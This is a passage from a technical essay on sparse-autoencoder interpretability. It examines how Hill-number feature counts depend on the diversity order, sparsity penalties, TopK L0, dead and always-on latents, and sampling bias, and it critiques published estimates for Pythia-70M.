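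The chain rule for entropy generalizes this result, and it was also the basis for dividing F into a per-input count and an effective number of distinct inputs. This is a good reason to use order 1 when calculating how much different inputs or groups of latents contribute to the total.

### Whether order 1 is optimal

Bereska and colleagues claim that the exponential of Shannon entropy is the "theoretically optimal" feature count. They list several properties and say that these determine Shannon entropy uniquely, up to a constant factor, but the argument fails because they leave out the chain rule.

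One property on the list is additivity. If items are classified in two independent ways, such as by three equally common colours and four equally common shapes, the entropy of the combinations is the sum of the two entropies, and the effective numbers multiply to give 12. This is true at every order, because the sum of (pᵢrⱼ)^q over all combinations is the product of Σ pᵢ^q and Σ rⱼ^q. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2025) lists additivity among the properties of the Rényi entropy of order q, which is the logarithm of D_q. Two other properties on the list also hold at every finite order above 0, namely that small changes in the shares have small effects and that equal shares give the maximum.

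The optimal order for coding depends on which average length one minimises. Shannon entropy, which corresponds to order 1, is the lower limit on the ordinary average length of a coded message. If long messages cause disproportionate problems, for example because they might overflow a buffer, one can minimise an exponential average instead. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* explains that the limit is then a Rényi entropy of another order.

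Taken literally, the last property, that adding a feature with positive probability always increases the count, holds only for order 0. At order 1, for example, ten equally used latents give F = 10. If an eleventh latent then takes 90% of the mass and the others share the remaining 10% equally, the grouping rule gives F = exp(h(0.1)) × 1^0.9 × 10^0.1 ≈ 1.74. Characterisations of Shannon entropy usually require only that the entropy of n equally likely outcomes increases with n, a weaker condition that every Rényi entropy satisfies.

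The chain rule is what singles out Shannon entropy, as Leinster's book explains. If a count must satisfy the grouping rule above, with groups weighted by their mass, it must have order 1. But that rule is a choice about how groups should combine, and a count of features doesn't obviously have to follow it. Adding the counts of separate groups, as order 0 does, would be at least as natural.

Leinster starts instead from six properties that a measure of diversity should have:

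- The order in which one lists the species makes no difference.
- A species with zero abundance makes no difference.
- Small changes in the abundances of the species present have only small effects.
- A community with a single species has a diversity of 1.
- The replication principle holds for communities with the same abundance pattern.
- If two communities have no species in common, making one of them more diverse without changing its size never lowers the diversity of the whole.

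He proves that a measure has all six properties if and only if it is a Hill number of some order. This is a strong argument for using Hill numbers, but it doesn't favour order 1. The theorem also allows negative orders, which give extra weight to the rarest species and can produce a count higher than the number of species present. In the eight-latent example, the Hill number of order −∞ is 1/0.05 = 20, although only seven latents fired. Negative orders have all six properties, but ecologists normally leave them out for reasons of interpretation.

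Other fields have not settled on order 1 either. Martino and Elvira set out five conditions for an effective sample size, similar to Leinster's, and argue that the whole family satisfies them. They then used simulations to find which order best approximated the theoretical definition of effective sample size, which compares the variances of two estimators. Orders above 2 gave the best approximation in the two scenarios they tested. They could test the orders this way because they had an independent target to compare them with. For a count of features, the corresponding target would be the number of features the network represents, which is known only in artificial models.

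### Choosing an order for a sparse autoencoder

Order 0 is suitable for measuring how much of a dictionary is in use. *ELROND* (2026), a study of image-generating diffusion models, trained SAEs of six sizes on the same 50,000 gradients, allowing 32 active latents per input. As the dictionary grew from 2,048 to 65,536 latents, the number selected at least once rose from 1,497 to 9,228. The researchers concluded that most of the extra capacity went unused and chose the smallest dictionary. For that decision, they needed to know whether latents were used at all. However, order 0 can't distinguish a latent selected once from one selected thousands of times, and it depends heavily on the number of inputs examined.

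Orders between 0 and 1 still emphasise rare latents, but less strongly than order 0. Pasarkar and Dieng give an example in which a measure of order 1 is about 3 for a collection with four classes, because one class is so rare that it adds little to the count. They recommend orders from 0.1 to 0.5 for assessing the diversity of images from generative models, and infinite order for detecting duplicates, since it responds most strongly when many items are the same. Their measures take similarity between items into account, so the advice may not carry over exactly to activation shares. Even so, a low order similarly suits a researcher who cares about rare features, while order 2 or higher suits one who wants to know whether a few latents dominate.

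Order 1 lies between these uses. It weights each latent exactly in proportion to its share, and it is the best choice for dividing a total among inputs or groups. It is less suitable as a single summary, because a high value can come from many weak latents or from fewer, stronger ones.

Combining orders can help separate these cases. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the order-1 count by the number of live latents in a sample and calls the ratio dictionary utilisation. It measures how evenly the live latents are used. The paper's Cross-Chunk autoencoder, which encodes the average activation over a passage of text and predicts the average for a neighbouring passage, had more than five times the utilisation of a standard autoencoder that processes one token at a time. It may not have used more latents, since the ratio can also rise if fewer latents are alive. Dictionary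 B above has a utilisation of 100%, compared with 20% for dictionary A, although A's effective count is twice as high.

As of October 2026, no published SAE study appears to report a full diversity profile of activation shares. He and colleagues define effective numbers of nonzero entries at different orders. *Unknown sparsity in compressed sensing* (2015) defines similar numbers and connects them to Hill's work in ecology. Both papers measure the sparsity of individual signals, not how an SAE uses its dictionary over many inputs. Bereska and colleagues give the general Hill formula in an appendix but use order 1 throughout their experiments. For Pythia-70M they also report the number of latents that fired, which gives a second point on the profile.

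A full profile would require no further training or inference, because every D_q comes from the same activation masses as F. It would be most useful for comparisons between networks, such as Bereska and colleagues' finding that dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) reduced the effective count by up to 50%. If the profile fell at every order, one could say without qualification that the latents had become less diverse. If it fell at order 1 and rose at order 2, the SAE would have lost weak latents while its strongest ones became less dominant, as happened to the words in Srivastava's experiment.

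## How the sparsity penalty changes the count

Anything that distorts the activation masses distorts the whole diversity profile. The L1 penalty in an SAE is an obvious source of distortion. Raising its coefficient λ reduces the number of latents that fire, but it also weakens those that still fire, and some lose a larger fraction of their mass than others.

### The budget argument

Bereska and colleagues justify magnitude as a measure of abundance by treating total activation as a limited resource. Their appendix restates this argument in terms of rate–distortion theory, which studies how few bits are needed to describe a signal to within a given error. They substitute total activation for bits. But total activation doesn't measure information in a fixed unit. If all of a layer's activations were twice as large, the total would double, yet the latents would convey the same information.

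λ is also a price and doesn't fix the size of any budget. The earlier calculation showed its effect when the dictionary vectors have length 1. If r is again the component along dᵢ that the other latents leave unreconstructed, the best activation is

zᵢ = max(0, r − λ/2)

*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* gives a condition of the same form, with λ in place of λ/2 because its loss halves the squared error. The units also show that the r/λ in Bereska and colleagues' appendix can't be right. The loss adds λzᵢ to a squared error, so λzᵢ must have the units of a squared activation, and λ the units of an activation. This means λ can be subtracted from r, but r/λ would be a pure number.

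Subtraction takes the same amount from strong and weak activations, which is a larger fraction of the weak ones, so raising λ can change the shares and therefore F. If raising λ divided every magnitude by the same factor instead, that factor would cancel out of the shares, and F would not depend on λ through the magnitudes.

At the optimum, all active latents have the same marginal contribution, whether they fire at strength 0.1 or 10. A small increase in any active latent's activation would reduce the squared error at a rate of λ, because otherwise a different activation would give a lower loss. This also contradicts the claim that magnitude is proportional to marginal contribution.

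The subtraction is exactly λ/2 only if the active latents' directions are perpendicular. If two latents fire together and the cosine of the angle between their vectors is c, the penalty lowers each activation by (λ/2)/(1 + c). In the earlier example of five features in a plane, each activation would fall by 0.38λ for two neighbouring features, which are 72° apart, and by 2.6λ for two non-neighbouring features, which are 144° apart. The penalty can therefore lower the same latent's activation by different amounts on different inputs, depending on which other latents are active.

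### Why the count can fall or rise

Suppose four latents fire equally often, at strengths 4, 2, 2 and 1. Without shrinkage, F is 3.57. If λ is 1, the penalty subtracts 0.5 from each strength, leaving 3.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and F falls to 3.30. If λ is 2, the penalty subtracts 1 from each, so the fourth latent stops firing, the others are left at 3, 1 and 1, and F falls to 2.59.

When each latent has a constant strength and all fire equally often, a higher λ cannot raise the count. Subtracting the same amount from two unequal strengths increases the ratio between them, so the running totals of the ranked shares cannot fall. By the test in the previous section, the whole diversity profile falls or stays the same.

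When latents fire with unequal frequencies, a larger sparsity penalty can raise the count F, even if the network and the dictionary stay the same. Suppose one latent fires 100 times at strength 1 and ten others fire twice each at strength 5. Their masses are 100 for the first and 10 for each of the others, which gives F ≈ 6.3. Subtracting 0.5 from every firing halves the first latent's mass to 50 but only reduces the others' to 9 each, and F rises to 8.4. Subtracting 0.9 leaves masses of 10 and 8.2, and F is nearly 11. Subtracting 1 stops the first latent from firing, and F drops to 10.

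There is a simple way to predict the direction of the change. Let fᵢ be latent i's share of all firings. If a small increase in λ takes the same amount from every firing, F rises when

Σ fᵢ ln pᵢ > Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and falls when the left side is smaller. In other words, F rises if a latent chosen by drawing a random firing typically has a larger share than one chosen by drawing a random unit of mass. The two sides are −1.08 and −1.84 in the example with the frequent latent, and −1.50 and −1.27 in the example with four latents. A researcher could calculate both sides from an existing SAE, although retraining with a different λ would also change the dictionary, which the formula ignores.

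The effect can be very large in a dictionary with a long tail. Consider again the 32,768 latents with masses proportional to 1/rank, for which F was about 1,500. There are two extreme explanations for the unequal masses:

- All latents fire equally often but at different strengths. If λ/2 is only a thousandth of the top latent's strength, the penalty silences all but about 1,000 latents, and F falls to about 110.
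- All latents fire at the same strength but with different frequencies. The penalty then takes the same fraction of every mass, and F stays at about 1,500.

Real dictionaries presumably lie between these extremes. Bereska and colleagues found that feature importance follows a power law in Pythia-70M, but this doesn't show where between the extremes a real dictionary lies, because importance combines strength and frequency.

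### Shrinkage in trained autoencoders

These calculations assume that the latents reach the optimum for every input. Statisticians call finding that optimum the LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator) problem, and usually solve it by iteration. An SAE's encoder has to approximate the solution with one matrix multiplication, a fixed offset and a ReLU. An offset of −λ/2 is exactly right if the dictionary vectors are perpendicular, but when they overlap, the right offset depends on which other latents are active, so it changes from input to input. Feature Starvation argues that when vectors are nearly parallel, the optimum also changes too abruptly between inputs for such a simple encoder to approximate.

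Trained SAEs nevertheless show the predicted bias. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeats a direct test. The researchers recorded which latents were active on held-out inputs, kept that selection and the dictionary fixed, and readjusted the magnitudes to minimise reconstruction error alone. For an SAE with an L1 penalty, the readjustment closed 91% of the reconstruction gap and raised the magnitudes by nearly a quarter on average. A TopK autoencoder also improved somewhat, because its encoder is approximate too, but its average magnitude didn't change. This is good evidence that the L1 penalty causes the bias, because we wouldn't expect a generally poor encoder to err in one direction.

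An average increase of a quarter doesn't show whether F changed. If every latent's mass rose by a quarter, the shares would stay the same, and so would F. F would change only if some latents recovered proportionally more than others, as the subtraction formula predicts. One correction suggested by the test is to calculate F from the readjusted magnitudes and report it beside the original value, though this would not restore latents that the penalty had reduced to zero.

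*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* also reports a magnitude loss of up to about 25% for an L1 autoencoder with an L0 of about 22 on the third layer of Pythia-70M. This is weaker evidence about the latents, because the loss is measured by comparing the total magnitude of the reconstructed vectors with that of the originals, and incompleteness alone can make a reconstruction too small. A TopK autoencoder in the same study, with an L0 of 128 and no penalty on magnitude, still lost about 5%.

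### The sweep over penalties and dictionary sizes

Bereska and colleagues tested how much their count depends on these choices. They used multi-task sparse parity, an artificial problem in which each input has 12 data bits, divided among three tasks, and a label that selects one task. The network has to compute whether the selected task's four bits contain an odd or even number of ones. They trained SAEs on the activations of a network with 64 hidden neurons, using 32 to 1,024 latents (0.5 to 16 times the layer's width) and λ set to 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10. They repeated each combination with five random seeds and three SAEs.

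With a sparsity penalty of λ = 0.01, the count kept growing with dictionary size across the whole range tested. At 0.1 and above it levelled off, and at 10 the penalty suppressed the features entirely. Bereska and colleagues compare the problem to measuring a coastline, whose measured length grows as the ruler gets shorter. They attribute the growth at 0.01 to the SAE splitting single features into spurious fragments, and they take the plateau as evidence that a strong enough penalty makes the count reflect the network's own structure.

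The plateau is weaker evidence than it appears. The result at λ = 10 already shows that a curve can be flat because the SAE has stopped working. The penalty also limits resolution, because a latent fires only if its r exceeds λ/2. At λ = 0.1, the SAE misses any detail that would add less than 0.05 to the reconstruction, however many latents it has. The penalty may therefore act like the ruler in the coastline example, in which case a larger dictionary would make no difference, whether or not the data had finer detail.

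However, this limit can't fully explain the plateau. It prevents an SAE from adding small corrections to a broad latent, but narrower latents can still replace the broad one, because a latent that fits an input exactly gives a lower loss at any λ where the broad latent would have fired. The plateau could also arise because the task has a limited number of distinct patterns, as Bereska and colleagues believe, or because the additional latents died during training.

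Further measurements on the same SAEs could help distinguish these explanations. The plateau's height should be similar at λ = 0.1 and λ = 1 if it reflects the network, but should change with λ if it reflects the penalty's resolution. The number of live latents at each dictionary size would show whether the SAE used the extra capacity, and the reconstruction error would show whether it was missing anything substantial. Bereska and colleagues argue from the plateau's existence and don't discuss its height. They chose this task because its ground truth limits the number of meaningful features, but they don't state the limit or compare it with the count.

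They also varied λ from 0.001 to 10 in toy models with known features. The correlation between the SAE-based count and a reference value was stable over most of this range but weakened at the strongest penalty. Halving every count or adding 10 to each wouldn't change the correlation, so the test supports using the count to rank similar models but provides little evidence about whether its absolute value is right.

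### Why λ = 0.1 has no fixed meaning

The same λ is a weaker penalty for larger activations. Multiplying every activation vector by c has the same effect on the optimum, apart from scale, as dividing λ by c, so doubling the activations is equivalent to halving λ. This qualifies Bereska and colleagues' conclusion that comparisons remain valid as long as the SAEs have identical configurations.

In the example with four latents, λ = 1 gave an F of 3.30. In a second network that is identical except that its activations are half as large, the latents have strengths of 2, 1, 1 and 0.5. The same λ reduces these to 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and F is 2.59. A researcher who used the same settings for both networks would conclude that the second had about 22% fewer effective features, even though both represent the same things in the same proportions.

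In their study of adversarial training, Bereska and colleagues used the same sparsity penalty, λ = 0.1, for networks of many widths trained on attacks of various strengths. They found that the count sometimes doubled and sometimes fell by up to 60%. But adversarial training or a change of width may change the typical size of a layer's activations, and that alone could raise or lower the count. They don't describe putting the activations on a common scale, so it isn't clear how much of the effect comes from the features themselves.

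*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* notes that activation sizes vary drastically between models and layers, and rescales every vector to a length of √N before training. This makes λ comparable but also removes the differences in length between inputs, which changes how much each input contributes to the pooled shares. Dividing all vectors from a layer by one constant, such as their root-mean-square length, would preserve those differences. The strength of λ also depends on whether the training code sums the squared errors of the N coordinates, as Bereska and colleagues' formula does, or averages them. Averaging makes the same λ effectively N times as strong.

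### Autoencoders that don't penalise magnitude

Shrinkage led researchers to develop SAEs that control sparsity in other ways. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main ones.

| Autoencoder | What controls sparsity | Direct penalty on magnitude? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard L1 | λ | Yes |
| Gated | λ, applied only to the decision to fire | No |
| TopK | The number of latents kept per input | No |
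| BatchTopK | The average number kept per input over a batch | No |
| JumpReLU | A learned threshold for each latent and a penalty on L0 | No |

A gated SAE uses separate paths to determine whether a latent fires and how strongly, and the L1 penalty applies only to the first path (*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). JumpReLU sets an activation to zero if it is below the latent's threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. For a single latent, this corresponds to minimising (r − zᵢ)² plus a fixed penalty for firing. The best choice is zᵢ = r if r² exceeds the penalty and zero if it doesn't, so the latents that still fire keep their full strength. Another approach, which *Aligned Training* combines with its own method, replaces |zᵢ| in the penalty with |zᵢ|ᵖ and lowers p towards zero during training, which makes the penalty more like a fixed penalty for firing.

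A fixed penalty per active latent still reduces F, but less than subtraction does. In the long-tailed dictionary where latents differ only in strength, a threshold that kept the top 1,000 latents unchanged and removed the others would reduce F from about 1,500 to 180. Subtraction with the same cutoff reduced it to 110. Most of that drop came from losing the tail, and the rest from distorting the shares of the remaining latents.

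Replacing an L1 autoencoder with one of these designs doesn't isolate the effect of shrinkage, because the dictionary changes too. Shi and colleagues report that removing shrinkage accounted for only a small part of the gated SAE's improvement in fidelity, and that most of it was associated with better dictionary directions. At many sites in the networks, the gated SAE also achieved the same fidelity with about half the L0. A difference in F between the two types could therefore come from the removal of shrinkage, the change in dictionary or the lower L0.

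Penalising magnitude also has the benefit of favouring one latent aligned with a direction over several partly aligned ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considers how a TopK autoencoder, which lacks this penalty, represents the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most. One latent aligned with that direction can reconstruct it perfectly, but so can several partly aligned latents whose other components cancel out. TopK does not favour the single latent if k is large enough to include the others. For example, two latents at 60° on either side of the direction can represent a component of strength 1 if both fire at strength 1. They count as two latents instead of one, and their total magnitude is 2 instead of 1, so an L1 penalty would be twice as large for them as for the aligned latent.

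In one experiment, TopK autoencoders for a layer of GPT-2 were trained with an added L1 penalty at four levels, with five random seeds at each. The penalty made the dictionaries from different seeds more similar, even in directions other than the principal component. A moderate penalty may therefore make F more reproducible, even though it biases the magnitudes.

### How the target L0 affects the count

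In a TopK autoencoder, the number of latents kept per input, k, plays a similar role to λ. Suppose every input contains one of two strong features, at strength 4, and one of eight weak features, at strength 1, with all combinations equally common. Suppose also that the dictionary has a correct latent for each feature. If k is 2, F is 4.35. If k is 1, only the strong latents fire and F is 2, so the count omits the weak features even though the network represents one of them on every input.

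Matching L0 is still not enough to make counts comparable. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* compares a TopK autoencoder with its own design, which combines an L1 penalty weighted differently for each latent with a small penalty on squared activations. Both reconstructed the same layer of Pythia-70M, with 4,096 latents and an L0 of about 128. The paper reports entropy as a fraction of its maximum, ln 4,096, with values of 0.755 for TopK and 0.899 for the new design. These convert to about 530 and 1,770 effective latents. The layer has 512 neurons, so the estimates are about 1.0 effective features per neuron with TopK and 3.5 with the new design.

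These numbers aren't quite values of F, because the paper's definitions use firing rates instead of magnitudes. The 86% concentration cited in the previous section is also based on firing rates, so the limits derived from it are, strictly speaking, limits on a count of firings. But the network, layer, dictionary size and L0 were the same, and the gap was far larger than the variation between random seeds. Reconstruction quality doesn't settle which count is better. TopK explained more of the variance, 90% compared with 85%, but had more dead latents.

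The cause of the gap is also unclear. The paper describes its method as penalising the most active latents more heavily and so spreading activity more widely, but its formula gives those latents the lightest penalty. The penalty on squared activations might contribute, since dividing an activation between two similar latents incurs a smaller penalty than concentrating it in one. In that case, some of the additional effective latents would result from the penalty.

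An unsuitable L0 can also damage the dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trained BatchTopK autoencoders on artificial activations with known features. Their smallest example had five features, with two active on average, and one feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five correctly. They then started another SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for those four features each acquired a positive component of the fifth. When the correlation was negative, they acquired a negative component instead.

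In a larger example with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, training with an L0 of 5 corrupted every latent. An L0 of 18 also produced mixed latents, but many others were still correct. F depends only on how much each latent fires, not on what its direction represents, so 50 mixed latents would have the same effective count as 50 correct ones with the same masses.

A low reconstruction error does not show that the L0 is right. At an L0 of 5, the corrupted SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary containing the 50 true features. When an SAE has too few active latents, it can reconstruct more with each latent by mixing correlated features, so training favours the wrong dictionary.

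Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing L0 by projecting many activation vectors onto every dictionary vector, ranking the projections, and examining one that ranks below those of the latents likely to be active. If latents represent single features, this projection should be close to zero, because most features are absent from any one input. In the larger example, the measure was lowest at the true L0 of 11. In the language model Gemma-2-2b, the L0 chosen this way also gave the best results on sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can predict a known property of the text. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low.

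JumpReLU autoencoders gave another indication of the right L0. As the researchers varied the sparsity coefficient, L0 tended to stay near 11 over a wide range of values. A plateau like this would be a better basis for an effective count than a default such as λ = 0.1, because the data would help determine how many latents fire. But these artificial examples had only 50 features in 100 dimensions, all with perpendicular directions. It is not known whether L0 would settle as clearly when features outnumber neurons, which is the situation ψ is supposed to detect.

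## Dead, rare and always-on latents

A sparsity penalty that is too strong can stop some latents from firing at all. Even in a well-trained SAE, some latents fire only once in millions of tokens, while a few fire on nearly every token. Adding thousands of the rare latents barely changes F, but adding a single latent that fires on nearly every token can cut F by three quarters.

### Dead latents

A dead latent has no activation mass, so its share is zero and it adds nothing to a Hill number of any order. Adding dead latents to a dictionary therefore leaves its diversity profile unchanged.

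Dead latents affect F indirectly, because the surviving latents have to represent the network's activity without them. Suppose eight latents represent eight features, each with a mass of 10, so F is 8. If one latent dies during training and no other latent takes over its feature, F falls to 7. If another latent starts to fire for both features, its mass doubles to 20 and F falls to 6.73. The network is the same in both cases. In a TopK autoencoder, the surviving latents fire more often on average. With k = 32, a million tokens always produce 32 million firings, which is an average of 3,200 per latent if 10,000 latents are alive and 32,000 if only 1,000 are.

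*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures, and that only 12 million of the 34 million latents in an earlier SAE were alive. Two changes reduced the dead share to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents. The researchers started training with each latent's encoder vector equal to its dictionary vector, and they added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Bereska and colleagues' own SAEs share weights between encoder and decoder, so these vectors stay equal throughout training, but their paper mentions no comparable loss term for dead latents.

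*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of dead latents can depend heavily on a detail of training. The paper replaced the encoder with a separate optimisation for each input and trained dictionaries of 12,288 latents on a layer of Pythia-160M with 768 neurons. In one version, 9,767 latents died. In another, which readjusted the active latents' magnitudes without the L1 penalty before each dictionary update, none died. L0 was similar in both. F could be at most 2,521 in the first version, or 3.3 per neuron, but as high as 12,288 in the second, or 16 per neuron, although about a quarter of the second dictionary consisted of near-duplicates. The first version also reconstructed the activations much less accurately, so a researcher would have had some warning of a problem.

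On the image model CLIP, no latents died in either version. The same training procedure can therefore leave most latents dead on one network and none on another, which would distort any comparison of their counts. Dead latents can also cause differences between types of SAE. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested several types on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. Matryoshka autoencoders, which are trained so that the first part of the dictionary can reconstruct the input alone, recovered the features best overall but did worse at low L0. The researchers attribute the worse results at low L0 to dead latents and not to the design itself.

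In their adversarial training experiments, Bereska and colleagues used four latents per neuron, so ψ could be at most 4, and at most 2 if half of the latents died. Pythia-70M is the only model for which they report how many latents fired. In their other comparisons, a lower feature count could mean that fewer latents were alive or that the live ones were used less evenly.

### How long a latent must be silent to count as dead

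Researchers define "dead" in different ways. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a latent is dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. Choi and colleagues count a latent as dead if it never fires on their evaluation data, which is 20 million tokens for language models and a standard set of validation images for vision models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also use the whole evaluation set and regard dead latents as wasted capacity and a sign of problems in training.

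A short sample can easily make a rare latent look dead. If tokens were independent, the probability of seeing no firings would be as follows.

| Average firing rate | 2.5 million tokens | 10 million tokens | 20 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once per million | 8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Once per 10 million | 78% | 37% | 14% |
| Once per 100 million | 98% | 90% | 82% |

The first column is roughly the size of the Pythia-70M sample. Bereska and colleagues used 20,000 texts and cut each to 512 characters, which comes to about 2.5 million tokens at four characters per token.

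F is nearly the same whether latents are dead or extremely rare. For example, an SAE might have an L0 of 50 and 1,000 equally used latents. Adding 10,000 latents that each fire at ordinary strength, but only once per 10 million tokens, raises F from 1,000 to 1,000.3, because together the new latents have only 0.002% of the activation mass. The same addition raises the order-0 count to 11,000.

### Rare latents with more mass

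Rare latents start to matter when their combined mass is larger. The next table again adds 10,000 rare latents to 1,000 equally used ones, but varies the rare latents' total share of the mass, which is split equally among them.

| Combined share of the rare latents | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11,000 | 1,010 | 1,002 |
| 1% | 11,000 | 1,082 | 1,020 |
| 10% | 11,000 | 1,743 | 1,233 |

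By the grouping rule, R rare latents with a combined share m multiply F by exp(h(m)) × (R/F)^m. Their number matters much less than their combined share. At a 1% share, a million rare latents would give an F of about 1,133, compared with 1,082 for 10,000. At order 2, the count rises from 1,000 to 1,020 because each common latent's share is 1% smaller, which lowers the sum of squares by about 2%. The rare latents' own shares add almost nothing to that sum.

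Order 1 is therefore a reasonable choice for a researcher who wants rare latents to affect the count without dominating it. But how well it limits their influence depends on their having little total mass, and it limited their influence only weakly in the earlier example with masses proportional to 1/rank.

### Latents missing from the sample

A finite sample makes F too low on average. Suppose a dictionary has two equally used latents and we observe only two independent firings. Half the time, both come from the same latent and F is 1. The rest of the time F is 2, so its average is 1.5, although the true value is 2. In larger samples too, chance makes the observed shares more uneven than the true ones, and some latents are missing.

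The bias is small once every latent has fired many times. With K equally strong latents and n independent firings, the estimated entropy is too low by about (K − 1)/2n nats, so F is too low by about that fraction. For 21,000 latents and a million firings, that is about 1%. Because F uses magnitudes, the bias increases when a latent's strength varies between firings. If each latent's strength has a standard deviation equal to its mean, the bias roughly doubles.

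Undersampling can distort comparisons more than individual counts. Suppose one network uses 1,000 latents equally and another uses 10,000, and we observe 10,000 firings from each. The estimates of F average about 950 and 5,640, so the second network seems about six times as diverse as the first when it is actually ten times as diverse. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, where they used the exponential of entropy to measure the diversity of factual claims in text from 27 language models. They point out that the same number of claims may cover a repetitive model almost completely but miss many of a more diverse model's rare claims.

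Their solution relies on coverage, which for an SAE would be the fraction of all firings that belong to latents already seen. It can be estimated from n₁ and n₂, the numbers of latents that fired exactly once and exactly twice:

coverage ≈ 1 − (n₁/n) × (n − 1)n₁ / ((n − 1)n₁ + 2n₂)

In a large sample, coverage is usually close to 1 − n₁/n. If many latents have fired only once, many others probably have not fired yet. Wright and colleagues calculated the coverage for each model and discarded claims at random until every sample had the same coverage as the least complete one. This method works well in the example above, where the network with 10,000 latents has a coverage of about 63%. Reducing the other sample to 1,000 firings gives it the same coverage and an F of about 564, which restores the correct ratio of ten to one.

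Ecologists use the same two numbers to estimate how many species exist, including those they haven't seen. The Chao1 estimator adds n₁²/(2n₂) to the number observed. Among 10,000 firings from 10,000 equally used latents, about 6,320 latents would appear, 3,680 of them once and 1,840 twice. Chao1 gives

6,320 + 3,680² / (2 × 1,840) = 10,000

which is exactly right. When latents differ in frequency, the estimator gives a lower bound. To see why, let μᵢ be the average number of times latent i fires in a sample of this size. If firings are independent, the expected numbers of latents that fire zero times, once and twice are Σ e^(−μᵢ), Σ μᵢe^(−μᵢ) and ½ Σ μᵢ²e^(−μᵢ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the first is at least the square of the second divided by twice the third. Chao1 needs whole-number counts, so one would apply it to firings and not to activation mass.

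### How sampling an autoencoder differs from sampling a forest

An SAE can't have more than D live latents, whereas an ecologist has no upper limit on the number of undiscovered species. If the dictionary in the last example had 12,000 latents, between 10,000 and 12,000 would be alive. Only 6,320 fired, so counting every latent that didn't fire as dead would give 5,680 dead latents, but the Chao1 estimate implies at most 2,000. A Chao1 estimate above D would mean that an assumption had failed.

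The assumption most likely to fail is that firings are independent. A latent for a topic such as baseball may fire dozens of times in one document and never in the next hundred. Suppose each of 1,000 documents contains a burst of ten firings from one latent, chosen at random from 10,000. About 950 latents will appear, each having fired at least ten times, so n₁ is zero. The estimated coverage is then 100% and Chao1 adds nothing to the observed count, although the next document has about a 90% chance of containing a new latent.

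Counting documents instead of firings solves this problem. About 905 latents appear in exactly one document and 45 in exactly two, so the estimated coverage is only about 10% and Chao1 again gives about 10,000. Any subsampling should also remove whole documents. In a convolutional network, the equivalent unit is the image. Neighbouring positions show much the same content, so 10,000 images provide far fewer independent observations than they have positions.

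It is also easier to collect more data from an SAE than from a forest. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, measured how often the latents in some of their SAEs fire over 100 million tokens. Statistical corrections for unseen latents are most useful when a researcher can't run the network on more text.

### The counts for Pythia-70M

Bereska and colleagues used a separate SAE for each attention, MLP (multilayer perceptron) and residual-stream site they examined in Pythia-70M. They shuffled the texts with three random seeds and found that the counts levelled off after about 20,000 texts. In the layer 1 MLP discussed earlier, about 21,000 of the 32,768 latents fired, so roughly 11,800 never did.

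A level curve is good evidence that F has nearly converged, but not that most of the silent latents are dead. The sample was only about a quarter as long as the 10-million-token window in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Even if all 11,800 silent latents were alive and together had 0.1% of the mass, F would rise by less than 1%, which would be hard to see on a graph. The count of 21,000 could still grow substantially with more text.

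The paper gives F for this layer as 5,600 in its discussion of rare activations and as 10,000 in a figure caption. The text also refers to twentyfold compression, which matches the higher value. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap, since the higher value is almost double the lower one and the curves had levelled off. Anyone citing the result should give both values.

Across the network, MLP layers had the highest counts and attention layers the lowest. The counts rose in the early layers, fell in the middle, rose again and then fell at the end. Bereska and colleagues compare this to earlier findings that intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the set of activations, also peaks in early to middle layers. Each site had its own SAE, though, so differences in the number of dead latents could account for some of the pattern. Publishing the number of latents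 that fired at each site would help test this.

### Always-on latents

The table shows how the count changes when a new latent with a share m of the total mass is added to 1,000 equally used latents.

| Share of the new latent | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,001 | 1,001 | 1,001 |
| 10% | 1,001 | 694 | 93 |
| 30% | 1,001 | 232 | 11 |

In a layer with 512 neurons, ψ would be 1.95 with the original latents and 0.45 with the 30% latent included. Adding one latent therefore reverses the conclusion about whether the layer is in superposition.

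Adding a latent can lower the count, contrary to Bereska and colleagues' claim that adding a feature always raises it, and in a large dictionary the latent doesn't have to be dominant to do so. If the new latent takes a share m of the mass, the grouping rule gives a new count of exp(h(m)) × F^(1−m), where F is the original count and h is the binary entropy. The count rises by at most 1, which happens when the new latent has the same share as each of the others. Once m exceeds about e/F, the new count is lower than the original. That threshold is 0.27% of the mass for an F of 1,000 and 0.05% for an F of 5,600.

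An always-on latent can easily exceed these thresholds. If an SAE has an L0 of 50 and all firings are equally strong, a latent that fires on every token has 2% of the mass, which reduces an F of 1,000 to about 960. If the same 20 latents are among the 50 active on every token, they have 40% of the mass, and F is about 410. A single latent would have to fire about 21 times as strongly as the others to reach 30%.

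Always-on latents also make networks seem more alike. If a latent has 30% of the mass in each of two networks and the second network uses twice as many other latents as the first, its F is only 62% higher, because 2^0.7 ≈ 1.62. But if the other latents are the same and the always-on latent has 10% of the mass in one network and 30% in the other, F differs by a factor of three.

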